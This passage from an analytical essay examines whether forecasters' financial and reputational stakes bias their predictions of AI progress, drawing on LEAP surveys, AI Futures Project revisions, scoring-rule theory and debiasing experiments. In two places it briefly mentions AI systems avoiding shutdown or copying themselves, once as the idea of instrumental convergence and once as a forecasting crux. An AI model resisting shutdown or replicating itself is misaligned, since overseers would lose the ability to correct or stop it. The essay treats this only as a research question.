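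Getting 32 rather than 20 is not surprising, because the 408 comparisons overlap so much. If they were all independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time. But four groups make only six pairs, so each pair accounts for 68 comparisons, and many of those repeat one question for a different year or ask for a low, middle or high estimate. A group that happens to include a few extra enthusiasts will differ on many of these at once.

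### What the comparison could have missed

A single comparison between two groups of 76 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, which is 9 percentage points if forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points. The experiments on wishes suggest a typical effect of about 4 points, which a comparison of this size would detect less than a quarter of the time. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the experts into groups makes the tests less powerful.

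The 408 comparisons are more informative together. If everyone in the industry group leaned 4 points towards fast progress and the other three groups agreed with each other, we would expect roughly 60 significant results. A lean of that size across the whole group therefore looks unlikely, though the overlap makes any such count unreliable.

However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 worked for other major AI companies or had contributed to leading models, and 35 came from elsewhere. If only the first 20 leaned towards fast progress, by 10 points each, the industry group's average would rise by 2.6 points and we would expect about 37 significant results. LEAP's 32 significant results are therefore compatible with a fairly large bias among the people who probably have the most money at stake.

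Those 20 may also differ from their colleagues. About 18% of the experts invited worked at a top AI laboratory, but only 8% of those who responded did. A $167 payment is little incentive for an engineer who owns millions of dollars in shares. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI safety, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Reweighting the panel to correct for these differences in response rates hardly changed the overall forecasts, but the tests between groups used the unweighted answers.

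Profession is also a crude measure of a person's stake. The policy group includes staff of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI; the AI Now Institute, which criticises the AI industry; and the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. Opposite biases within the group could cancel out in its average. Some economists own shares in chipmakers, and some professors advise startups. A better test would ask panellists what they own and compare shareholders with everyone else. Questions about the value of technology companies would suit this comparison, because a shareholder's preferred answer is obvious. LEAP's fourth wave included such questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

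The experts disagreed a lot. Differences between people accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. A bias can matter even if it is too small to explain this disagreement. If two equally large groups differed by half a standard deviation, the difference would explain only about 6% of the variance in their forecasts, but the groups' averages would still be 10 points apart.

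### The panel and the company leaders

The LEAP panel's forecasts are much more cautious than those of AI company leaders. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. LEAP's experts were asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for 2030, and their average answer for the rapid one was 23%.

This figure is a forecast of the share of panellists who would choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030, though it is easy to misread as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone would answer 25% if they were sure that a quarter of the panel would choose that scenario, but also if they saw a one-in-four chance that everyone would. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report because of this problem, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

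The gap is still wide on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers LEAP's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all desk work for at most five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median forecast for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists was 2050, assuming this happens before 2100.

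Since the industry group as a whole resembled the economists, working for an AI company does not seem to be enough to make someone predict AGI by 2029. The leaders might exaggerate because they are speaking to investors, while panellists are answering researchers. Selection probably also contributes, because few people would found an AI company unless they expected AI to advance quickly. But the leaders also know the most about unreleased models. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups were too cautious.

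The published highlights of the eighth wave treat experts as one group, so they provide no new evidence about industry staff. But they do allow a comparison with superforecasters, who generally don't work in AI and so probably have smaller stakes in it. In 2025, superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 86% of the cases where the two groups differed significantly. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for self-driving cars' share of American ride-hailing trips in 2030 was 8%, while the experts' was 20%.

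By spring 2026, the superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts on two important questions. Their median date for AGI was 2047, and they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. If experts had a constant bias towards early dates, something else must have outweighed it. On the one question that LEAP repeated from 2025, about AI's impact by 2040, the superforecasters' forecast moved about twice as far as the experts' but remained slightly lower. The groups' stakes had presumably stayed much the same, so new evidence seems to have changed the gap between them more than any difference in stakes did.

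### Researchers who work towards AGI

LEAP groups people by profession, whereas the older comparison by AI Impacts separates AI researchers who work on AGI from those who don't. The older comparison found a much larger gap, with AGI researchers expecting human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did.

AI Impacts suspects that optimists are more likely to choose AGI as a career, and argues that most of the resulting bias is in the smaller group, the AGI researchers. Suppose AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2060 on average, and the tenth of them who work on AGI expect it in 2042. The other nine-tenths must then average 2062. If 2060 is the unbiased date, the AGI researchers are 18 years too early and the rest are only two years too late. An analyst who used the midpoint between the two groups, 2052, would still be eight years too early.

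This calculation assumes that both groups are equally knowledgeable. AI Impacts could not check this because it had no separate measure of knowledge. Futurists, who write about the future but mostly do not build AI, gave slightly earlier dates than the AGI researchers, which suggests that expertise was not the reason for the early dates. But the dataset has only six statements by futurists since 2000, and futurists have their own stakes, since a dramatic prediction can sell books.

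The comparison also differs from LEAP's in ways that would widen the gap. It mostly uses public statements, which are prone to publication bias, and it includes forecasts from many years. LEAP asked everyone the same questions at about the same time and gave them historical figures to start from. LEAP had no separate category for people who had chosen to work on AGI. The small differences it found between professions therefore do not contradict the gap of two decades.

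Researchers can partly fill this gap by testing what people know. In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI professionals about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety and their reactions to its main arguments. Participants fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned participants were the least familiar with AI safety ideas.

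Some people may be unconcerned because they haven't read the safety arguments, or they may have skipped the arguments because they were never worried. Familiarity with safety ideas is also different from knowing how fast AI will improve, and people at safety organisations will score well on a test of terms they use at work. The approach is still useful. If shareholders and non-shareholders with the same scores on a broad test of AI knowledge gave different forecasts, that would be better evidence of bias than the gap between AGI researchers and their colleagues.

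### Dates within a forecaster's lifetime

Age is a good test of wishful thinking because people don't choose it. A 60-year-old who hopes that AI will cure ageing has a stronger motive to believe the cure will come soon than a 30-year-old with the same hope.

In 1993, Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, looked at people who had predicted that humans would upload their minds into computers, and compared their ages with the dates they gave. The writer Kevin Kelly later reported that the dates fell around each person's seventieth birthday. He named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to this law, people predict that a technology they hope for will arrive just before they die.

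Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea on AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used the MIRI dataset, which AI Impacts later analysed too, and which contained 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. They compared each date with the year in which the forecaster could expect to die. If the law held, many of the predictions would fall just before that year, but they found no such cluster. Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Such a date is near enough to be interesting and far enough away to be safe from embarrassment, so a different stake, the forecaster's reputation, might explain the pattern.

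This result counts against the specific claim that people choose the last date from which they could still benefit, but it does not rule out a weaker form of wishful thinking. For example, if someone expects to live until 2070 and hope makes them predict 2045 instead of 2060, their forecast is biased by 15 years but does not fall just before the date they expect to die.

Comparing forecasters of different ages would be a better test. If people simply predicted a date shortly before their own death, someone born ten years later would give a date about ten years later. If age made no difference, this kind of wishful thinking would be unlikely. LEAP records panellists' ages, so its data could be used for this, though older experts also have different training and remember earlier disappointments in AI.

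The test also becomes less useful as forecasts get shorter. Almost everyone can expect to be alive in 2030, so a forecaster who gives that date may have no reason to shift it to fall within their lifetime. Even the LEAP experts' median of 2050 falls within the expected lifetime of a typical panellist, who was about 37 in 2025. Age could still matter for people over 60 or so. An analyst could also compare people who are seriously ill, or caring for someone who is, with healthy people of the same age.

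### Following people who join or leave AI companies

Comparing groups of forecasters cannot rule out that their members already differed. Tracking the same person's forecasts over time removes much of this problem, because lifelong optimism cannot explain why a forecast changes in the month the person receives shares.

Comparing forecasts from before and after a job change can still mislead. Suppose a researcher becomes convinced in March that AGI is near and joins OpenAI in June. Her September forecast would give an earlier date than her February one, but her shares would not have caused the change. The study therefore needs several forecasts from before she joined, preferably from before she applied.

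She would also learn things at OpenAI that outsiders don't know, so if her forecast moved to an earlier date after June, the change could reflect new information. Two other groups could help to separate the effect of information from the effect of stakes. People who join a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models before release, gain access to models without gaining shares. People who leave an AI company and sell their shares lose the financial stake at once, but what they know remains useful for at least a few months. If insiders learn that progress is faster than outsiders think, the explanations predict the following changes.

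| Explanation | Joins an AI company | Joins a government testing body | Leaves a company and sells shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | Earlier date | Earlier date | Little change at first |
| Financial stake | Earlier date | No change | Later date |
| Optimists choose the job | No change, already early | No change | No change |

Real departures don't cleanly isolate the effect of stakes, because some people leave after they stop believing in the company's plans, and others, such as Kokotajlo, may keep their equity. The study should record why people left and compare all of them with colleagues who stayed.

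Anthropic's listing offers another way to test the effect of stakes. Everyone knows in advance that the restriction on employees' share sales lasts until spring 2027, so nobody will learn anything new about AI when it ends. Researchers could ask the same employees for forecasts shortly before and after the restriction ends, and ask employees of a company without a similar date as a comparison. They should include everyone who becomes free to sell, even those who keep their shares. People may sell because they have become less optimistic, so comparing sellers with non-sellers would reintroduce a selection effect.

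Having too few participants would be a serious obstacle. Suppose 5% of LEAP's 339 experts, or 17 people, joined an AI company in a year, and that individual forecasts typically changed by 15 points for unrelated reasons. The study would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if joining moved forecasts by at least 10 points. Detecting an effect of 5 points with two equal groups would require about 140 people who joined and 140 who did not.

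LEAP already collects much of the necessary data, since it surveys the same people repeatedly and asks for their main affiliation when they enrol. In the eighth wave, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question from the first wave again, nine months later. It asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. Of these, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports only an average change for all experts, which does not show whether those who had changed employer moved differently. To test this, it would need to ask panellists about their employer and shares in every wave. Murphy and colleagues also mention earlier surveys that matched some AI researchers to their previous answers, and these could be combined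 with employment records to make the same comparison.

Individual cases are much weaker evidence than such a study would be, because one person's forecasts rarely stay comparable for long enough to isolate the effect of a stake. For example, Besiroglu's bet on mathematics and his later argument for a distant AGI date concerned different questions with different definitions of success.

### Forecasts that move against the forecaster's interest

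People with a strong stake can be expected to accept evidence they like more quickly than evidence they dislike. The AI Futures Project is a useful case because it has revised its forecasts in both directions and published its reasons each time. The record sheet lists Kokotajlo's stake as "earlier", mainly because his reputation rests on expecting powerful AI soon.

The project's posts use several easily confused milestones. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is more advanced: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.

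| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 most likely, but medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors think it likely in 2027 |

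The first row explains some of the confusion about how far the project's forecasts have moved. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, not their median. An analyst who recorded 2027 as the original median would overstate the later delay, although Kokotajlo's median did move from 2028 to about 2030 during 2025.

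This delay went against the interest listed on the record sheet, so it is some evidence against strong bias. Suppose an unbiased forecaster would publish a later date 90% of the time after slow progress, and a biased one only 40% of the time. Seeing the later date would then lower the probability of bias from 50% to 31%. The earlier dates published in 2026 are much less informative, because both kinds of forecaster would probably publish earlier dates after fast progress. Litt's statement in February 2026 that he expected to lose his bet also went against his interest, though only $750 and some pride were at stake.

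However, it is not entirely clear whether Kokotajlo's interest in 2025 favored an earlier or a later forecast. Someone famous for predicting AGI in 2027 has a reason to postpone the date as 2027 approaches, since a missed prediction would be embarrassing. The project had also advertised its willingness to revise its forecasts, and a later date supported that reputation. The test therefore works only if, before the revision, the analyst recorded which direction the interest would push the forecast.

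*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported in February 2026 that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. This was an unwelcome result for Lifland and Kokotajlo to publish about their own scenario, although they had chosen the measures and done the grading themselves. By July, more data had raised the figure to about 75%.

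The April revision shows where a stake could influence a forecast. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) based the revision mainly on the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR of the longest software tasks AI can complete, in terms of how long they take a person. Some of their reasons were mechanical, such as adding results for new models, but others required judgement. For example, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

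Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon doubled every four months, so on a simple exponential trend this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved by roughly a year and a half. The project's model is more complicated, but an analyst can use this kind of calculation to separate the part of a revision that comes from new data from the part that depends on the forecaster's impressions. Motivated reasoning can affect the second part much more. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount, but he works for the same project and shares much of Kokotajlo's stake.

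Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then began to use coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers. The estimates came from people with different stakes. They report that an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average speed-up of 4 times. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on 2 times. He gave the Anthropic staff's estimate some weight without accepting it, but how much weight to give it was again a matter of judgement.

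In November, the project made its largest change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. The chance of such a speedup by then had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

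The new dates fit the authors' interests, since they believe AI companies are unprepared and use the post to call for a pause. But they do not seem to have exaggerated what their methods implied. Adding METR's estimate to their existing model gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028. They concluded that one would probably arrive during 2027, which is within this range. However, they chose which simple extrapolations to include after seeing METR's estimate, and one of these relied on Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI performs.

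*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that in the same month Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for large-scale risks, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. A group that warns about catastrophes probably gets more attention when a major danger looks close, so this revision also matched its interest and is little evidence for or against bias. A move from 2028 to 2031 after disappointing results would have been more informative.

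The two revisions are not independent either. Sentinel's head has forecast with Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that Lifland of the AI Futures Project was one of Samotsvety's leaders and that the team's members were selected for their interest in AI. People who know each other and read the same reports will often change their minds together, whether or not they share a bias.

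Some forecasters may have reacted too slowly because they distrusted people with stakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that many of the November updates should have happened months earlier, and asked why people had needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress. An obvious reason is that both companies benefit from being believed. But METR's estimate supported their claims, so forecasters who had dismissed the claims as marketing had ignored useful evidence. Mowshowitz also thought some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

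## Asking for forecasts in ways that weaken the pull of stakes

An analyst who runs a survey can try to limit the influence of stakes before collecting forecasts. The usual method is to pay for accuracy. But a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, makes honest reporting the best strategy only for forecasters with no other stake.

### How an outside stake changes the best answer

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q. The organiser pays a[1 − (1 − q)²] dollars if the event happens and a[1 − q²] dollars if it does not, which turns the Brier score into a payment of at most a dollars. Raising q slightly increases the first payment at a rate of 2a(1 − q) and reduces the second at a rate of 2aq. The forecaster does best where the expected gain from raising q further equals the expected loss:

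p × (1 − q) × M₁ = (1 − p) × q × M₀

Here M₁ is what an extra dollar is worth to the forecaster if the event happens, and M₀ is what it is worth if the event does not happen. Economists call this the marginal utility of money, and it usually falls as people get richer. Rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × M₁/M₀

The reported odds equal the true odds times the ratio of the two marginal utilities. If an extra dollar is worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event happens, the ratio is 1 and the forecaster reports p. If the reward is small compared with the forecaster's wealth, the ratio depends almost entirely on their outside stake.

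A shareholder who will be twice as rich if AI reaches some milestone would value an extra dollar half as much in that future, assuming logarithmic utility. If she believes the chance is 50%, her true odds are 1 to 1. Multiplied by one half, they become 1 to 2, so she reports 33%. Her report works as insurance because it pays more in the future where she is poorer. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

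| True belief | Report if twice as rich after the event | Report if ten times as rich | Report if half as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 67% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 95% |

This kind of hedging moves forecasts in the opposite direction from wishful thinking. A shareholder's hopes raise her forecast, but hedging lowers it. A translator who fears for his income would hedge by reporting a higher chance that AI replaces translators. If hope raises the shareholder's belief from 40% to 50% and she then hedges, she reports 33%, below her unbiased forecast. A survey with large accuracy rewards could therefore find no gap between shareholders and other people even if the shareholders' beliefs were biased.

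Paying for accuracy cannot draw out honest forecasts of some catastrophes. Someone who expects money to be worthless after the event has an M₁ of zero, and does best by reporting 0% whatever they believe. If they think a dollar would keep a hundredth of its value, they do best by reporting about 0.25% when they believe 20%. A very good outcome has a similar effect, because an extra dollar would matter little to someone AI had made enormously rich. Rewards for accuracy therefore favour forecasts of an uneventful future over forecasts of either extreme.

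*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) reprints the general result, which Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler first published in 1988. It covers scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes. All three methods reveal the expert's true belief if each extra dollar is always worth the same to the expert, but they can produce a false report if it is not and the expert also has a stake in the event.

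### Do people hedge?

Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, extended the theory to all proper scoring rules and all risk-averse people, and tested it in an experiment. According to the 2010 version of their paper, 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso bet on rolls of two ten-sided dice. The researchers used dice to know the right probabilities, which ranged from 3% to 90%. Participants could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs (about $9 at the time) under a quadratic scoring rule. Some also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened.

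Under the formula, someone with logarithmic utility who thought only about the money in the experiment would report an even chance as 50% with no bonus, 42% with the small bonus and 27% with the large one. Risk-averse people also shift their reports towards the middle to make their payment more certain, so with the small bonus they should overstate chances below 25% and understate those above. With the large bonus they should understate all chances.

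Participants with a bonus reported significantly lower probabilities, although the effect sizes did not always match the theory. Knowledge cannot explain the difference, since nobody can be better informed about dice.

Other participants received 2,000 francs and could bet some of it on the event. In theory, anyone who bets some but not all of the money should report the same probability whatever they believe. That probability is 50% if a winning bet pays double the stake and 25% if it pays four times the stake. Armantier and Treich found that people who bet more on an event also misreported its probability by more.

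The theory implies that an analyst who surveys investors may learn nothing about their private beliefs that the market does not already show. Suppose a forecaster can freely buy contracts that pay $1 if an AI milestone happens. She buys until another contract is no longer worth its price to her. By then her purchases have changed M₁ and M₀ so much that her best report under a small reward is the contract's price. Kadane and colleagues also mention particularly extreme results in an example with a market at equilibrium.

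An engineer filling in a survey is unlikely to bother hedging. Suppose she will have $2 million if the milestone happens and $1 million if it does not, and the survey pays at most $100 for accuracy. Reporting 33% instead of 50% is worth only about $2.80 to her. In the dice experiment, the bonus was about as large as the reward, and participants had both in front of them. Hedging is therefore a bigger worry for large prizes and professional traders than for an ordinary expert panel. But a $100 reward also gives the engineer very little reason to be honest if she has any reason not to be.

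### Partial fixes for payments

The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that small rewards solve the problem, because the value of an extra dollar hardly changes when the sums are small. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti’s Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the expert's fortune, apart from the reward, must also be independent of the event. Shrinking the reward removes the distortion caused by the reward's own risk, but the shareholder who believes the probability is 50% still does best by reporting 33%.

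Smaller payments do not always reduce the shading, either. Armantier and Treich prove that smaller payments can increase it for people whose relative risk aversion falls as their income rises. In their experiment, multiplying the payments by ten made the biases larger, while hypothetical payments produced less biased but noisier answers. In practice, the best argument for small rewards is that few people will bother to hedge for a sum as small as $2.80.

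Another method pays forecasters in lottery tickets, so that a better score gives them a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. Someone with no other stake then has no reason to misreport their belief, however much they dislike risk. An outside stake still distorts the answer, because the prize is worth less to the forecaster in the future where they are already rich. With a prize of $100,000, the engineer who will have either $1 million or $2 million would report a true belief of 50% as 34%, hardly better than before.

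Researchers can deal with stakes in a laboratory, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether a participant receives only their bonus or only their accuracy reward. A survey organiser cannot do this with an employee's shares. Armantier and Treich conclude that accurate measures of belief may be hard to obtain outside the laboratory.

A bet about a catastrophe can pay the worried side in advance, because winnings would be worthless afterward. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to cause human extinction. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030.

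This bet is also a loan, so it reveals less about Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems to. If we ignore interest, he expects to gain only if he puts the chance of catastrophe above 50%. If he could borrow elsewhere at 3% a year above inflation, the threshold would fall to about 27%. At 5.5% it would fall to zero, so someone who needed cash might accept the bet without expecting any catastrophe. An organiser who uses prepaid bets should also ask whether the forecaster would take a similar loan with no catastrophe clause. The sceptic also has to trust the other side to repay years later.

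Paying for accuracy is often easier on nearer questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular safety test by 2028, because they will resolve while money keeps its normal value. This rewards careful forecasting in general, but it cannot reward an honest answer about extinction. An organiser can also pay forecasters immediately, based on how their answers compare with other people's, though this has its own problems.

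The remaining option is to ask people whose wealth does not depend on the event. Few people are fully independent of it, since most pension funds own shares in technology companies, but most people come close enough. Someone whose total wealth would be 5% higher after the event would report a true belief of 50% as 49%. A panel of such people would avoid most of the hedging but lack some of the knowledge that employees of AI companies have. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A penny for your thoughts*, end their survey of elicitation methods by discussing the trade-offs of using incentives at all. For an AI panel, a flat fee with a small accuracy prize seems a sensible compromise.

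### Mock lawsuits and the weaknesses of one's own case

Even a perfect payment scheme would reveal only what forecasters believe, and a shareholder's sincere belief may be too optimistic. Some researchers have therefore tried to change how people with a stake think about the evidence. The best-known experiments use a mock lawsuit.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each predicted how much a judge who had read the same material had awarded, and earned a dollar for coming within $5,000 of the actual award of $30,560. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and both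 paid legal fees for every five minutes that passed without one.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report a series of experiments in which people were randomly assigned the role of motorcyclist or driver. Across the experiments, the motorcyclists' predictions were almost twice as high as the drivers'. Both sides had the same information, so the roles themselves must have caused the gap. People who learned their role only after reading the testimony showed no such bias. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

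AI forecasters cannot read the evidence before they acquire a stake, but they can say how they would interpret new evidence before they see it. Before a new model's test results appear, an analyst can ask each forecaster what date they would give after a high score and after a low one. A forecaster who later dismisses a low score as uninformative would then have to explain why they had said it would change their date.

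The effect of roles may be smaller than the first experiments suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. People who knew their role before reading again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. The researchers still considered the replication successful. Their data also suggest that knowing one's role reduced settlement entirely by changing how people weighed the legal arguments.

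Babcock and colleagues tested a remedy on 98 business students, whose grades depended on the money they won or lost. Half read a warning that people in lawsuits often overlook the weaknesses of their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses of theirs.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
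| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The list cut the gap by nearly four-fifths, but with only 49 pairs, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about $3,000 to $31,000. Babcock and colleagues also acknowledge that some students may have guessed what the researchers wanted. And two sides can converge on the wrong number, so a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts.

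The warning alone probably did little. In earlier work, telling people about the bias changed neither their predictions nor their chance of settling, because they expected their opponent to be biased but not themselves. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, Loewenstein's research found that writing an essay from the opponent's point of view did not work either, but that listing the holes in one's own case "helped a bit". This is a smaller effect than the table suggests, and perhaps a more realistic one.

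It is not clear how well the remedy works on professionals. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 American law students, note that earlier research found lawyers prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements too. But the students had read their case half an hour earlier, whereas an AI researcher who has argued for short timelines for ten years knows the standard objections and has answers ready.

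A survey that asks forecasters to list reasons they might be wrong should ask every group. If only company employees had to list reasons for delay, the panel's average would probably move later whether or not the employees were biased. Each person should be asked why the event might come earlier than they forecast and why it might come later. Better still, the analyst could ask only a random half of the panel to make these lists. If listing reasons moved shareholders later and well-known sceptics earlier, compared with similar people who made no list, the analyst would have direct evidence that each group had been neglecting unwelcome arguments.

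### Anonymity, wording and written reasons

Anonymity removes most of the reasons for strategic reporting but does not reduce wishful thinking. Leaving names out of the published table may not be enough to hide who made each forecast. The first LEAP report included only 20 people from the five leading AI companies, so a table of answers by employer and job title would let colleagues identify some of them. Complete anonymity would also prevent the analyst from measuring anyone's accuracy or seeing how their forecast changed after they took a new job. It is better to give each person a permanent code, have someone who does not analyse the forecasts keep the list of names, and publish results only for groups of ten or more.

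Precise wording leaves less room for stakes to influence an answer, as the forensic experiment suggested. It also prevents some disagreements that have nothing to do with stakes. For example, one reader of a Forecasting Research Institute study could not tell what a question about dangerous AI abilities required. One possible reading included an AI system breaking into secured private computing clusters and running across them, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. Two people with the same views about the future of AI could answer 60% and 15% if the first assumed an easy reading and the second a hard one.

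A precise question can also fail to capture the issue it was meant to settle. Litt conceded his bet about the *Annals of Mathematics* before any AI paper had appeared there, because he thought the underlying question was settled. It helps to ask a precise question and a broad one together and compare the answers. If shareholders and others agree on the precise question but not on the broad one, they may be using different definitions. Litt was also the judge of the bet, even though he had money on the result. Survey designers should choose a judge with no stake, or two judges with opposing stakes.

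Written reasons let the analyst see which evidence a forecaster relied on, but they are hard to compare. The 1995 experiment made comparison easier by asking participants, after the negotiation, to rate the importance of 16 arguments from 0 to 10. Eight favoured the motorcyclist and eight the driver. An AI survey could do the same with eight arguments for early dates and eight for late ones. Suppose shareholders and non-shareholders know the same facts, but shareholders rate recent coding results at 9 and the limited economic effects of AI at 3, while the others give both a 6. The analyst then knows which arguments the two groups weigh differently and can ask about them. The analyst can't tell from the ratings who is right, since shareholders may have good reasons to trust the coding results.

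### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

If people with opposite stakes examined each other's reasons for long enough, their biases might cancel. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Its report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

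The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, also paid for the project. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would come soon and would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

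| Median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log odds, a scale on which a rise from 0.10% to 0.20% is about as large as one from 10% to 18%. Even the smaller figure overstates the debate's effect, since many participants did not attribute their changes to the other side's arguments.

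An earlier and larger attempt had a similar result. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked specialists and superforecasters about several threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though they argued for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments.

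Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle in the 2023 project, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Some of their other forecasts were also closer than their headline ones. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median forecast of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

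The cruxes could not resolve much of the disagreement before 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

It is unclear whether stakes kept the two sides apart. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post argued that the stakes were unequal, because AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas superforecasters lose little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%. This is a fair point about the concerned group, but superforecasters' reputation also rests partly on not being carried away by dramatic stories. The concerned group also moved five points against its apparent interest, while the sceptics hardly moved.

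The different starting points may explain more. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. Eight weeks of discussion produced arguments but little new evidence to test these ideas. But in 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once their forecasts are common knowledge between them. So the participants must either have started with different beliefs or have doubted each other's judgement, perhaps because they suspected the other side had a stake.

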